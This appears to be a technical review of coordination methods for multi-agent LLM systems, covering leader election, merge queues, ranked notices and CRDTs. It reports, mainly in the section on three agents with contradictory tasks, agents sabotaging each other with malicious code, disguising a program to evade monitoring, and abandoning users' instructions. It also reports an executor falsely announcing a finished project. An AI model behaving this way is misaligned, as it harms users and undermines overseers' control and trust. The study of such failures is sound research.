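*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could elect a leader themselves. The researchers connected 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model in a network where each agent could message only its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, they asked every agent whether it was the leader. A run succeeded if exactly one answered yes.

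Every agent had a unique name, so the agents could always have chosen a leader by passing on the alphabetically first name each had heard. The agent with that name would have become leader. The name would have reached everyone within D rounds, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents, and the researchers allowed 2D + 1 rounds.

| Model | Successful elections |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
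| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

Across the benchmark's tasks, some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a method without telling their neighbours. In a separate test of larger networks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell to nearly zero with 100 agents. Newer models would probably do better, but a few lines of code solve this problem every time.

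Elections can also turn into disputes. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript from an election that was still undecided in its ninth round. The agents formed rival blocs based on the model family they thought they belonged to. One agent, a Qwen model identified as a Gemma in its prompt, produced more than 17,000 characters of reasoning for that round's vote.

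Naming one agent leader and another follower doesn't necessarily prevent conflicts. In an experiment in *Theory of Scene* (2026), two copies of a model had ten steps to divide eight balls, and had to avoid choosing the same one. With random variation set to zero, they never completed the task, even when they had the public roles of leader and follower. Some randomness separated them on some steps, but made them worse at a task in which they had to choose the same ball. The roles presumably failed because they didn't specify which ball each agent should take. A rule such as "the leader takes the lowest-numbered ball and the follower takes the highest" would have specified this.

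*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that messages between language models can drift in meaning over several rounds, even when no step contains an obvious error. This is another reason to let ordinary code record who the leader is and compare term numbers.

### Merge queues

A merge queue is a program that sets the order in which branches enter the main version of the code. It takes the branch at the front, combines it with the latest main version and runs the tests. If they pass, the queue merges the branch, and if they fail, it sends the branch back to its author. This catches semantic conflicts that the tests cover, because the queue tests each branch together with everything that enters before it.

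According to *monorepo tooling*, a guide for developers who use parallel coding agents, Uber's main branch passed its checks only 52% of the time before the company introduced a merge queue, and over 99% afterwards. Before the queue, developers had to revert up to 10% of changes on the worst days, although each had passed its own tests.

A queue that tests one branch at a time can become very slow. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, or about one every three seconds. If each test run took ten minutes, such a queue could merge only 144 a day.

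Uber's queue saves time by testing several combinations in parallel. While it tests branch A, it can also test A with B, and A with B and C, assuming that the earlier branches will pass. If A fails, the other two results are useless. At 30,000 changes a day and ten minutes per test, about 208 tests would have to run at once. Even if only 1% of branches failed, the assumption behind the last of those tests would be correct only about 12% of the time. A queue can reduce this waste by letting changes to unrelated parts of the code merge independently.

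Like the merge check described earlier, a queue stops the timeout dispute only if its tests cover both agents' conditions.

### Cursor's planners and workers

A leader can also be an agent that decides what the others should do. Cursor adopted this approach after trying two others with a group of equal agents. Locks slowed the group down. With version checks, which Lin describes as simpler and more robust, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They worked for long periods without progress, which is a livelock even if no agent reverts another's edits.

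Cursor then tried several ways of dividing responsibility, which Lin describes in the February follow-up:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| A planner writes a plan, an executor hands out its tasks to workers, and a judge decides whether to run another round | Solved many coordination problems, but each round waited for the slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change during a round |
| One executor plans and hands out tasks continuously, without a judge | The executor paused at random, did workers' tasks itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't |
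| Planners create tasks and can appoint subplanners for parts of the project, while workers carry out the tasks | Cursor kept this design |

In the final design, planners write no code, and workers don't communicate with each other. Each worker uses its own copy of the repository and, when finished, sends the planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan. The system ran for a week building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

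Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. That rule had in effect given every worker the same standing goal of fixing any error. A single typo could halt the whole system, because many workers left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's fixes. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors and suggested cleaning them up on a separate branch before release.

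These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy, because Cursor ran no controlled comparison and also changed the agents' instructions along the way. But the final design makes revert wars less likely. Workers have one-off tasks, so they don't return to restore an earlier value. Only planners keep pursuing a goal, and a planner responsible for both the payment tests and the timeout policy could see that they conflict. If two subplanners split these responsibilities, each could keep creating tasks that undo the other's work until a planner above them noticed the pattern in their reports.

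### Two tests of team structure

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic compared three team structures. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The model had a larger effect on coordination. In groups of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because agents rarely worked on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

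This is weak evidence against leaders, because if every game is bad, the results can't show which structure would produce a better one. The CEO also had authority only because the other agents were prompted to follow it, whereas Cursor's software controlled which agent received which task.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In the prompt, the researchers told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They used a third as many output tokens as the agents that wrote the first proof, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

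The database probably mattered as much as the leader, because at one minute per helper, a single round of individual assignments would have taken the leader almost 17 hours. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, since the team had a newer model than the original team, a list of 59 intermediate results to prove, and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project.

### When the leader fails, slows the group or is wrong

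Another agent can take over from a crashed leader if the plan and the list of finished tasks are stored outside the leader's context. The new leader needs a higher term number so that ordinary code can refuse late instructions from the old one. A timeout won't detect a leader that is running but not doing its job, like Cursor's executor. It is better to check whether the group is still completing tasks, although a slow but useful task could set off a false alarm.

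Like a shared lock, a leader limits how many agents can work at once. A leader that spends two minutes on every hour-long task can keep at most 30 workers busy. Cursor reached such a limit when it added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent, so Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve merge conflicts themselves. Subplanners raise the limit, because a planner can direct 30 subplanners that each direct 30 workers.

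A mistaken leader can spread its error to every other agent. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including wrong claims about the network and ineffective plans. Workers should therefore be able to report that an instruction failed a test, as Cursor's workers could.

But a group without a leader may be wrong more often. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A leader has this advantage only if the other agents send it what they know.

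### Ranks fixed at launch

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, orders agents without a leader or making them take turns. Software between the agents and the shared artifact gives each agent a rank when that agent starts. The agents then work at the same time, but the result should match a run in which they worked one at a time in rank order. The protocol has three rules, for reads, notices and writes.

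When an agent reads something, the software filters out changes by agents with later ranks. An agent of rank j that reads object o receives

M(o, j) = the result of applying every write to o by agents 1 to j, in order of rank.

For a file, the software keeps a copy after each write and gives the agent the appropriate one. For something it can't copy, such as the list of running programs, it records the contents after each write. When a database query has to run on the live data, the software undoes the later-ranked writes, runs the query, and notifies the agents whose writes it undid so they can decide whether to make them again.

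Agents don't wait for those ranked before them, so the data an agent has read may still become outdated. If agent 1 changes something that agent 2 has already read, the software adds a notice with the new value to agent 2's context before its next inference step. Agent 2 decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. If agent 2 had already finished, the notice reopens its task. Agent 1 never receives notices about agent 2's writes.

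Writes take effect immediately, so they can arrive out of order. Suppose a product costs $100. Agent 1 has to set the price to $80, and agent 2 has to add $10 to whatever the price is. The correct result is $90, but agent 2 writes first.

| What happens | Live price |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 adds $10 | $110 |
| Agent 1 sends its write, and the software first undoes agent 2's addition | $100 |
| The software applies agent 1's write | $80 |
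| The software reapplies agent 2's addition | $90 |

If agent 2 had set the price to a fixed $50, the software would have recorded agent 1's write without applying it, because agent 2's value would have replaced it anyway.

Before a tool changes anything, it saves what it needs to undo the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the database's contents. Nothing can reverse an email or a payment, so the software blocks these actions until all agents with earlier ranks have finished for good. An undo also can't help a customer who has already paid the wrong price.

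### Why one-way notices can't form a circle

The agents in the halving example had no ranks and notified each other forever. Ranking them prevents this because every notice then goes from an earlier agent to a later one, so a chain of notices can never return to the agent that started it.

The same rule ensures that the run ends, provided each agent completes its own task and each repair in a limited number of steps. Agent 1 never receives notices, so it finishes as if it were alone. Agent 2 then receives no more notices from agent 1 and can make its final repairs. Agent 3 can then finish, and so on. In the halving example, agent 1 sets x to 32, and agent 2 corrects y to 16 and stops.

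Agents late in the order do most of the revising and waiting. In a group of ten, agent 10 may have to revise its work after changes by any of the other nine, and it can't finalize that work until they have all finished.

### Ten pairs of colliding tasks

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task that conflicts with each one. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model. A run was correct if its result matched that of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The table compares each method's speed and token use with those of running the tasks in sequence.

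| Method | Correct runs | Speed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About the same |
| Locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04× | Substantially more |
| Version checks | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| Ranks and notices | About 5% fewer than one after the other | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Version checks were slower than running the tasks in sequence because agents had to restart an average of 0.95 times per trial. With ranks, agents kept most of the speed of uncoordinated runs because they repaired their work instead of discarding it.

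In the canary tasks, agent A had to repair three services that were running a faulty image, while agent B copied the image of one of them, geo, to a new canary.

| Method | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 seconds | Good |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Bad |
| Locking | 53.1 seconds | Good |
| Version checks | 63.7 seconds | Good |
| Ranks and notices | 32.8 seconds | Good |

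With version checks, B had to start over and discarded about 32 seconds of work. Ranks put A before B. When A repaired geo after 15.7 seconds, the software notified B, which found that only the canary's image was wrong and corrected it with one command, completing the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change. A didn't need to know about the canary, because this order made B responsible for copying the repaired image.

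In the main failure, which occurred in five of the 100 ranked trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged how it affected its task. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often. It could become serious with a weaker model and more agents. If all 45 pairs in a group of ten agents collided as the pairs in these trials did, and each failed independently 5% of the time, only about 10% of runs would be entirely correct. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiment never had more than two agents.

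### What the protocol assumes

The guarantee depends on all agents using tools whose reads and writes the software can track. If an engineer, an autoscaler or an agent with an ordinary command line changes the cluster directly, nobody is notified. Restricting agents to trackable tools needn't make them less capable. Instead of giving agents a command line, Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent, which could inspect the cluster but not change it, build tools on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, and the agents that used them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a command line.

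The protocol assumes that each agent can do its task under any serial order, which is false when one task needs the result of another. Suppose agent 1 has to write tests for a function that agent 2 is adding. Filtered reads hide the new function from agent 1 even after agent 2 has written it, so agent 1 can never finish properly. Without coordination, agent 1 might have found the function by looking again. If the operator reverses the ranks, both tasks succeed, and the agent writing the tests gets a notice when the function changes.

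Operators can therefore relax the assumption by choosing one suitable order. They list which tasks depend on which others, then rank each task after those it depends on. If the dependencies form a circle, no such ranking exists, and operators have to combine or rewrite the tasks.

Ranking the agents doesn't help if, in either order, one agent's result makes another's goal false. This can happen even when a compromise exists. In the retry example, both agents accept values of T from 8 to 10, but each agent's repair overshoots that range. T ends at 20 if A goes first and at 5 if B goes first. Both runs are serializable and finish without a revert war, but neither satisfies both agents.

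### How ranks end the timeout dispute

Suppose agent A needs a timeout of at least 60 seconds, agent B allows at most 30, and A permanently ranks before B. At 09:00 A changes the timeout from 30 to 60, and at 09:10 B changes it back. When A checks again at 09:20, the software hides B's write because B ranks later, so A sees its own value of 60 and leaves the file alone. The exchange stops after two edits instead of sixty.

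The live timeout remains 30, and the payment tests still fail on the live system. If A runs the tests on the filtered copy, they pass, and A continues to report success. With the ranks reversed, the live timeout would stay at 60 and B would report that it complied with the policy. The operator therefore has to test every agent's condition on the live artifact and report any that fails.

The ranks must also belong to the standing instructions, not to individual runs. If the software gave each run a new rank, A's 09:20 run would come after B's 09:10 run. A would see 30 and change it to 60, and the revert war would continue even though the runs were in serial order.

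Permanent ranks create a problem for irreversible actions. The software holds back B's emails and payments until A has finished for good, but an agent with a standing goal never finishes. B would wait forever to send a single email unless the operator set a time at which A's earlier work counts as final.

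## Conflict-free replicated data

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) restricts edits to kinds that software can combine in any order, whereas locks, version checks, delays and fixed orders control when an agent's edit takes effect. Each agent changes its own copy immediately, and the copies exchange updates afterwards.

### The convergence guarantee

Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, call their guarantee strong eventual consistency. It has three parts:

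- Every update that reaches one working copy eventually reaches all of them.
- Every operation finishes.
- Copies that have received the same updates are in equivalent states.

They proved that either of two designs achieves the third part. In the first, copies send each other their whole state and merge it. The merge, written ⊔, must satisfy

x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x, (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z), and x ⊔ x = x,

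so the order, grouping and repetition of merges make no difference. The possible states must also have an order in which edits only ever move a copy upwards, and merging two states must give the lowest state that is at least as high as both.

In the second design, copies send each other individual operations. If two agents each make an operation before receiving the other's, the operations are concurrent and must give the same result in either order. The network must deliver each operation exactly once, and only after the operations that came before it.

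Neither design needs a leader or a vote, and the guarantee survives the crash of all but one of the machines.

### A counter, a field and a text

A CRDT counter keeps a list with one entry for each agent and merges two copies by taking the larger value of each entry. Suppose agents A and B share a count of fixed bugs that starts at 0. A adds 3 to its copy and B adds 2 to its own. Merging [3, 0] with [0, 2] gives [3, 2], a total of 5, and repeating the merge changes nothing. If each copy held only a single number, taking the larger would lose B's two bugs, and adding the numbers would count the same bugs again at every later merge. The counter records subtractions in a second list.

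A last-writer-wins field stores a timestamp and the writer's identity with each value, and the merge keeps the value with the highest timestamp. If agent A writes 60 with timestamp 7 while agent B writes 30 with timestamp 8, every copy ends with 30, and A's value disappears without an error. Preguiça (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, notes that ordinary clocks can put updates in the wrong order. If B's clock runs slow, B can read A's value and replace it, but the merge may still keep A's. Combining clock time with a count of earlier updates prevents this. A multi-value field, by contrast, keeps all concurrent values until a later write replaces them.

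Shared text is harder because each insertion shifts the positions of the characters after it. In Preguiça's example, both copies contain "012345". One agent inserts "A" at position 2 while another inserts "B" at position 4, counting from zero. If each copy applied the other's instruction unchanged, one would contain "01A2B345" and the other "01A23B45". A text CRDT instead records which characters B belongs between, so both copies end with "01A23B45".

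Merging text this way can produce a value that no agent wrote. If a settings file contains "timeout = 45" and one agent changes 45 to 60 while another changes it to 30, the merge removes the old digits and keeps both new numbers. Every copy of the file will then have the same wrong timeout, typically 6030 or 3060 seconds.

### Two agents that switch a field on and off

Suppose agent A's standing goal is to keep a program's alerts on, and agent B's is to keep them off. They share a last-writer-wins field, and updates take a minute to arrive.

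| Time | What happens | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A writes "on" with timestamp 1 | on | off |
| 09:01 | A's update reaches B | on | on |
| 09:10 | B writes "off" with timestamp 2 | on | off |
| 09:11 | B's update reaches A | off | off |
| 09:20 | A writes "on" with timestamp 3 | on | off |
| 09:21 | A's update reaches B | on | on |

The revert war continues even though the copies agree after every edit and the guarantee holds. Changing the merge rule wouldn't help, because the rule only chooses between concurrent edits, and here each agent has already received the other's edit and deliberately replaces it. Every revert also counts as a step upwards in the formal order, because the timestamp is part of the state.

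A data type can end this exchange only by making one of the changes irreversible. If the field could change from "off" to "on" but not back, the alerts would stay on after A's first write, and whoever chose that data type would have given A's goal priority.

### Undo is another edit

An undo adds to a CRDT's history rather than removing anything from it. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) proposes an algorithm in which an undo is a new operation that points to an earlier one and restores the value from just before it. The undo spreads to the other copies like any other edit, and so does the undo that reverses it. The history does at least let an operator count reverts.

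Undoing one's own change can also undo someone else's. Stewen and Kleppmann describe a black rectangle that user A turns red and user B then turns green. If A presses undo, five of the six applications they tested, including Google Slides and Figma, turn the rectangle black, which also removes B's change. An agent that uses undo only to withdraw its own change could therefore start a revert war. The sixth application, Miro, blocks the undo if another user has changed the item since, which would be safer for agents. Yjs, a popular CRDT library, by default lets an undo reverse the latest change no matter who made it.

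Reversing an edit may not restore the state that would have existed without it. Dolan (2020), in *The Only Undoable CRDTs are Counters*, considers a set in which an addition beats a concurrent removal. Suppose two agents each have a copy of the set containing the same item. One agent removes the item and puts it back, while the other only removes it. After the copies merge, the item is present, because the second agent's removal applies only to the original addition. If the first agent had done nothing, the item would be gone.

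Dolan proved that any CRDT in which agents can completely undo every operation is equivalent to a collection of counters, some of which may wrap around like a clock. Stewen and Kleppmann avoid this limit by restoring only the visible value while the underlying history keeps growing.

### Rules that span several items

Suppose total retry time must not exceed 30 seconds, and a file specifies two retries with a timeout of 10 seconds each. Agent A raises the number of retries to three in its copy, while agent B raises the timeout to 15 seconds in another copy. Each copy now totals 30 seconds, which is within the limit. But the two fields merge separately, so the merged file specifies three retries of 15 seconds each, or 45 seconds in total.

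Shapiro and colleagues define a conflict as concurrent updates that may each be correct but together break a rule. By that definition, this merge contains a conflict even though both fields are CRDTs. Storing the two numbers as a single last-writer-wins value would prevent the conflict, because the merge would keep one agent's whole pair, and each agent's pair obeys the rule.

Some rules are harder to fit into one field. In the earlier example of two agents that each pay $80 from a $100 account, a CRDT counter would correctly report a balance of −$60, but the account would be overdrawn. Giving each agent the right to spend $50 would prevent this, although neither could then pay $80 without first getting part of the other's allowance. *Invariant Safety for Distributed Applications* (2019) explains that an application may have to synchronise some updates to preserve such a rule. *IPA* (2018)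 describes a way to modify an application's operations so that the merged result still obeys the application's rules, and this method worked for most of the applications in the study.

A merge may also produce a result that no serial order of the edits would produce. Suppose a list should name one main server. Agent A adds server 1 and removes server 2, while agent B adds server 2 and removes server 1. If additions beat concurrent removals, both servers end up on the list. If the agents had run one after the other, the list would contain only the later agent's server. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* states more generally that no merge can restore a serial order when the order of the edits matters.

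### CodeCRDT's 600 trials

Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested whether agents could write a program together in one Yjs document. An outlining agent wrote the skeleton of a small web application with placeholders, which other agents filled in while receiving one another's edits. A final agent evaluated the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed each of six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel, up to five at once, and 50 times in sequence.

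| Task | Sequential | Parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

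The parallel runs took 13.1% longer overall. Pugachev points out that they were faster per character of code in five of the six tasks, but this is an advantage only if the extra code was useful. A language model gave the parallel programs 25% higher scores for performance and 7.7% lower scores for code quality, and nobody compared its scores with human judgments.

No merge failed in any trial, but the data type guarantees this whatever the agents write. The finished programs still contained errors that a type checker could find, about seven per program even in the best group, although the sequential programs usually had more.

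Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and estimated that 5–10% had semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same variable. But the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Any mix of those two groups would average at least 20%, so either the figures measure different things or at least one is wrong. Perhaps 5–10% is the rate per placeholder. If each placeholder had a 7.5% chance of conflict, a run with three placeholders would have at least one conflict about 21% of the time, and a run with 21 placeholders about 80%. The paper doesn't define the rates clearly enough to check this.

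### How two agents can claim the same task

CodeCRDT's agents claim placeholders without a lock:

1. Find a placeholder that nobody has claimed.
2. Write your name in its last-writer-wins field.
3. Wait 50 milliseconds for updates to arrive.
4. Read the field again. If it still contains your name, start work. Otherwise, try again.

Pugachev presents a proof that at most one agent can succeed, but the proof assumes the copies agree by the time an agent checks. The paper reports that updates take a median of 50 milliseconds and up to 200 at the 95th percentile. Elsewhere it says they take under 10 milliseconds, which would make failures rarer.

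Suppose A and B claim the same placeholder, each update takes 200 milliseconds, and B's name wins when the two writes meet.

| Milliseconds | What happens | Name in A's copy | Name in B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finds the placeholder free and writes its name | A | none |
| 10 | B finds it free and writes its name | A | B |
| 50 | A checks, finds its own name and starts work | A | B |
| 60 | B checks, finds its own name and starts work | A | B |
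| 200 | A's update reaches B, where B's name wins | A | B |
| 210 | B's update reaches A, where B's name wins | B | B |

The copies converge, as the CRDT guarantees, and now list B as the task's holder. But A has already been working on the task for 160 milliseconds and won't check again, so the shared document may end up with two versions of the same component. Pugachev found duplicate declarations but doesn't report whether double claims caused any of them.

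The protocol can fail even if every update takes exactly 50 milliseconds. If A writes its name at 0 milliseconds and B writes at 40, A checks at 50, but B's name only reaches A at 90. If updates take at most d, B can write just before A's name arrives, and B's update can then take another d to reach A. A must therefore wait at least 2d, or 400 milliseconds if d is 200. The wait must be longer if an agent can pause between finding a placeholder free and writing its name. Even then, the one update in twenty that takes over 200 milliseconds could cause a double claim.

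Lamport (1987), in *A Fast Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, discusses the same sequence of writing a name, waiting and checking, which Michael Fischer had suggested for processors that share one memory. Lamport warns that the wait must be long enough for the slowest possible memory access, and that on some computers the access time has no upper limit.

Letting one server grant each claim in a single step is more reliable. CodeCRDT already sends all its updates through one server, so this would be a small addition.

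### A shared workspace with explicit claims

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combines a CRDT for the files with a server that rejects an agent's claim to a file if another agent already holds it. In the main test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger across at least 15 files. The same model then scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
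|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate copies, with the later version of each file kept | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents with a shared CRDT | 11 | 0.575 |
| The same, with a prompt to coordinate | 7 | 0.588 |
| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

Agents working on separate copies did worse than a single agent because one agent's main file silently overwrote the other's, which is the last-writer-wins rule applied to whole files. Sharing a CRDT avoided that loss but scored only slightly higher than one agent. Adding the tools made the largest difference, though with so few runs that difference could be due to chance. The score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

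In a smaller test, agents announced their claims only in chat messages. In one of the two runs, which scored 0.088, both agents posted claims at the same time and neither noticed the clash.

The server could reject a claim but not a write, so agents could still edit files they hadn't claimed. Runs with such edits scored slightly higher on average. Judging by the logs, these edits often seem to have fixed something that was blocking a teammate.

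### Where CRDTs fit

CRDTs work best for data that agents only add to. If each agent requires only that a list contain certain items, and nobody can remove items, then one agent's addition can't break another's condition. Each agent makes at most one repair, and the edits settle whatever the timing. Logs, sets of findings, comments and counts of completed tasks can work this way. A rule such as "the list has at most ten items" can bring the conflict back. Khan similarly recommends CRDTs for text that agents add to, but not for values that exclude each other.

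*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) uses an add-only history as shared memory for agents. If one agent records a deadline of March 25 and another records March 26, the memory keeps both and marks the contradiction. Software can choose between them when an agent reads the memory, but that choice doesn't change the history. An agent can also retract a claim by its meaning, which suppresses every matching claim, including later ones. In the dispute over alerts, each agent could retract the other's value once, which would end the exchange but leave the field with no value.

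On 282 questions about contradictory facts, StateFuse and a memory that kept only the latest value both answered 97.5% correctly, because the latest fact was usually the right one. Of the two, only StateFuse showed that a contradiction existed. When it declined to answer doubtful questions, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, while the share of wrong answers fell only from at most 2.5% to 2.1%. Caution helped more in a simulated task where agents could verify a fact before acting. Agents that could see contradictions always succeeded, while those with only one value per fact acted wrongly 40% of the time. A simpler memory that kept all the values matched StateFuse on both tests.

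### Agents in shared documents

Some recent document editors treat an agent as another person typing. *AI agents as CRDT peers* (Willis, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company Electric in which an agent has its own cursor in a Yjs document. The agent reads the document, searches for a passage and inserts text there. The cursor's position is tied to nearby characters, so it stays correct while people type. Willis writes that Yjs "merges everything without coordination", but merging the characters doesn't keep their meaning consistent. If someone changes a figure in the introduction while the agent is writing a conclusion based on it, the agent will insert the conclusion in the right place but with the old figure.

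Comments avoid some of these problems. The editor in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) lets agents respond to a task by adding comments. Two agents that disagree can then each leave a comment, and a person can decide what to change in the text.

### Checking the merged result

CRDTs do not represent conflicts explicitly, as *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) notes, so a merged document may contain no sign that two agents disagreed. Software therefore has to test the merged version against every agent's condition, much as a merge queue tests code. For settings, the tests must include rules that span several fields, such as the limit on total retry time. Merged prose has to be read, because a merge can preserve contradictory statements, as happened with the retries in Khan's shared-text experiment.

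If the check fails, only one agent should make the repair. Otherwise, several agents might fix the same fault in different ways, as happened in the C compiler project. CodeCRDT assigns repairs to its evaluating agent, which uses the type checker to find conflicts and either fixes them or flags them for review.

Software can also judge competing claims before it stores them. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that scores each claim on its age, its verified evidence and its author's record. If the scores are too close, the software keeps both claims. On an artificial benchmark, it wrongly replaced or rejected a correct value in 12.7% of the cases it decided, compared with 23.3% for last-writer-wins. But it decided only 57.7% of cases, compared with 96.6% for last-writer-wins, so it produced fewer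 correct answers overall.

This method also loses the main advantage of a CRDT, because the result can depend on the order in which claims arrive. When agents submitted the same claims at the same time, the final state matched the expected one in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. No claims were lost, but different ones ended up marked as current. Unlike a CRDT, the software detects values that keep switching back and forth and freezes the field once the switching passes a threshold. In the alerts example, it would stop the exchange and leave the field at whichever value it last accepted.

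## Settling goals that cannot all be met

If no state is acceptable to every agent, locks, version checks, delays, ranks and merge rules can only determine whose condition goes unmet. In the timeout example, agent A's payment tests need 60 seconds and agent B's policy allows 30. Setting the timeout to 45 seconds is worse than choosing either value because it fails the tests and also breaks the policy.

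Someone therefore has to change a goal, rank the goals, or accept that one will fail. The company could exempt payments from its policy, decide that the tests matter more than the policy, or keep the value at 30 seconds and tell agent A to ignore the two failing tests.

If nobody decides between conflicting goals, the outcome often depends on the order in which the agents act. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) notes that granting requests in order of arrival can change who gets access, even if every agent's intentions stay the same. Refusing all conflicting requests removes this effect but may prevent useful work.

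### Three agents with contradictory tasks

In the August 2026 study described earlier, Anthropic also tested what agents do when nobody has made this decision. Three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

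Agents based on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as TypeScript so the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. Each rewrite was a one-off task, but it became something like a standing goal when programs kept watching the server and removing rival versions.

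Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one agent gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout.

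In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest application. The Rust agent proposed a contest that it expected Rust to win, and was careful not to seem to pick measures that favoured it. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

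*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the study, argues that this outcome was a failure for two of the three users. If only one version can serve as the backend, at least 240 of the 360 requests in each model's 120 runs would go unmet however the agents behaved. But the contest also took the choice away from the users, who may have wanted Go or TypeScript for reasons other than speed. When agents call a truce by leaving the decision to a person, they may not complete any of the rewrites, but the users get to choose. Anthropic's categories don't separate these two kinds of truce, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the agents served their users.

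The commentary also questions how much the experiment reveals about ordinary use, because the researchers assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights. Anthropic was responding to behaviour it had seen in a real deployment but doesn't describe the case. The experiment is therefore evidence of how such a conflict can develop, but it doesn't measure how often one occurs.

### Declaring plans before acting

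The three agents discovered the conflict only after they had started to interfere with each other. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol that would expose many such conflicts earlier. The protocol is for agents that work for different people or organisations, where nobody has authority over all the agents.

1. Before changing anything, an agent announces its aim, the files or other resources it will touch, and how long the plan remains valid.
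2. A coordinator, which is an ordinary program, compares the plans and sends a conflict report to agents whose plans overlap.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the other's position and can give reasons.
4. An owner or an appointed arbiter settles the conflict. If they can't, one side can escalate it, after which only the person or agent it was escalated to, or an arbiter, may rule. The coordinator rejects rulings from anyone else.
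5. If nobody rules before a deadline, the coordinator blocks all changes to the disputed resources.

In one demonstration, two Claude agents worked on a small web application with deliberate faults. Alice, prompted to act as a security engineer, chose to fix a bug in how login tokens expire. Bob, prompted to care about code quality, chose to remove duplicated login code. Their plans overlapped on two files. In separate model calls, Alice argued that the security fix should come first, and Bob agreed. After Alice's change, a version check rejected Bob's outdated edit, so Bob redid it on the new text.

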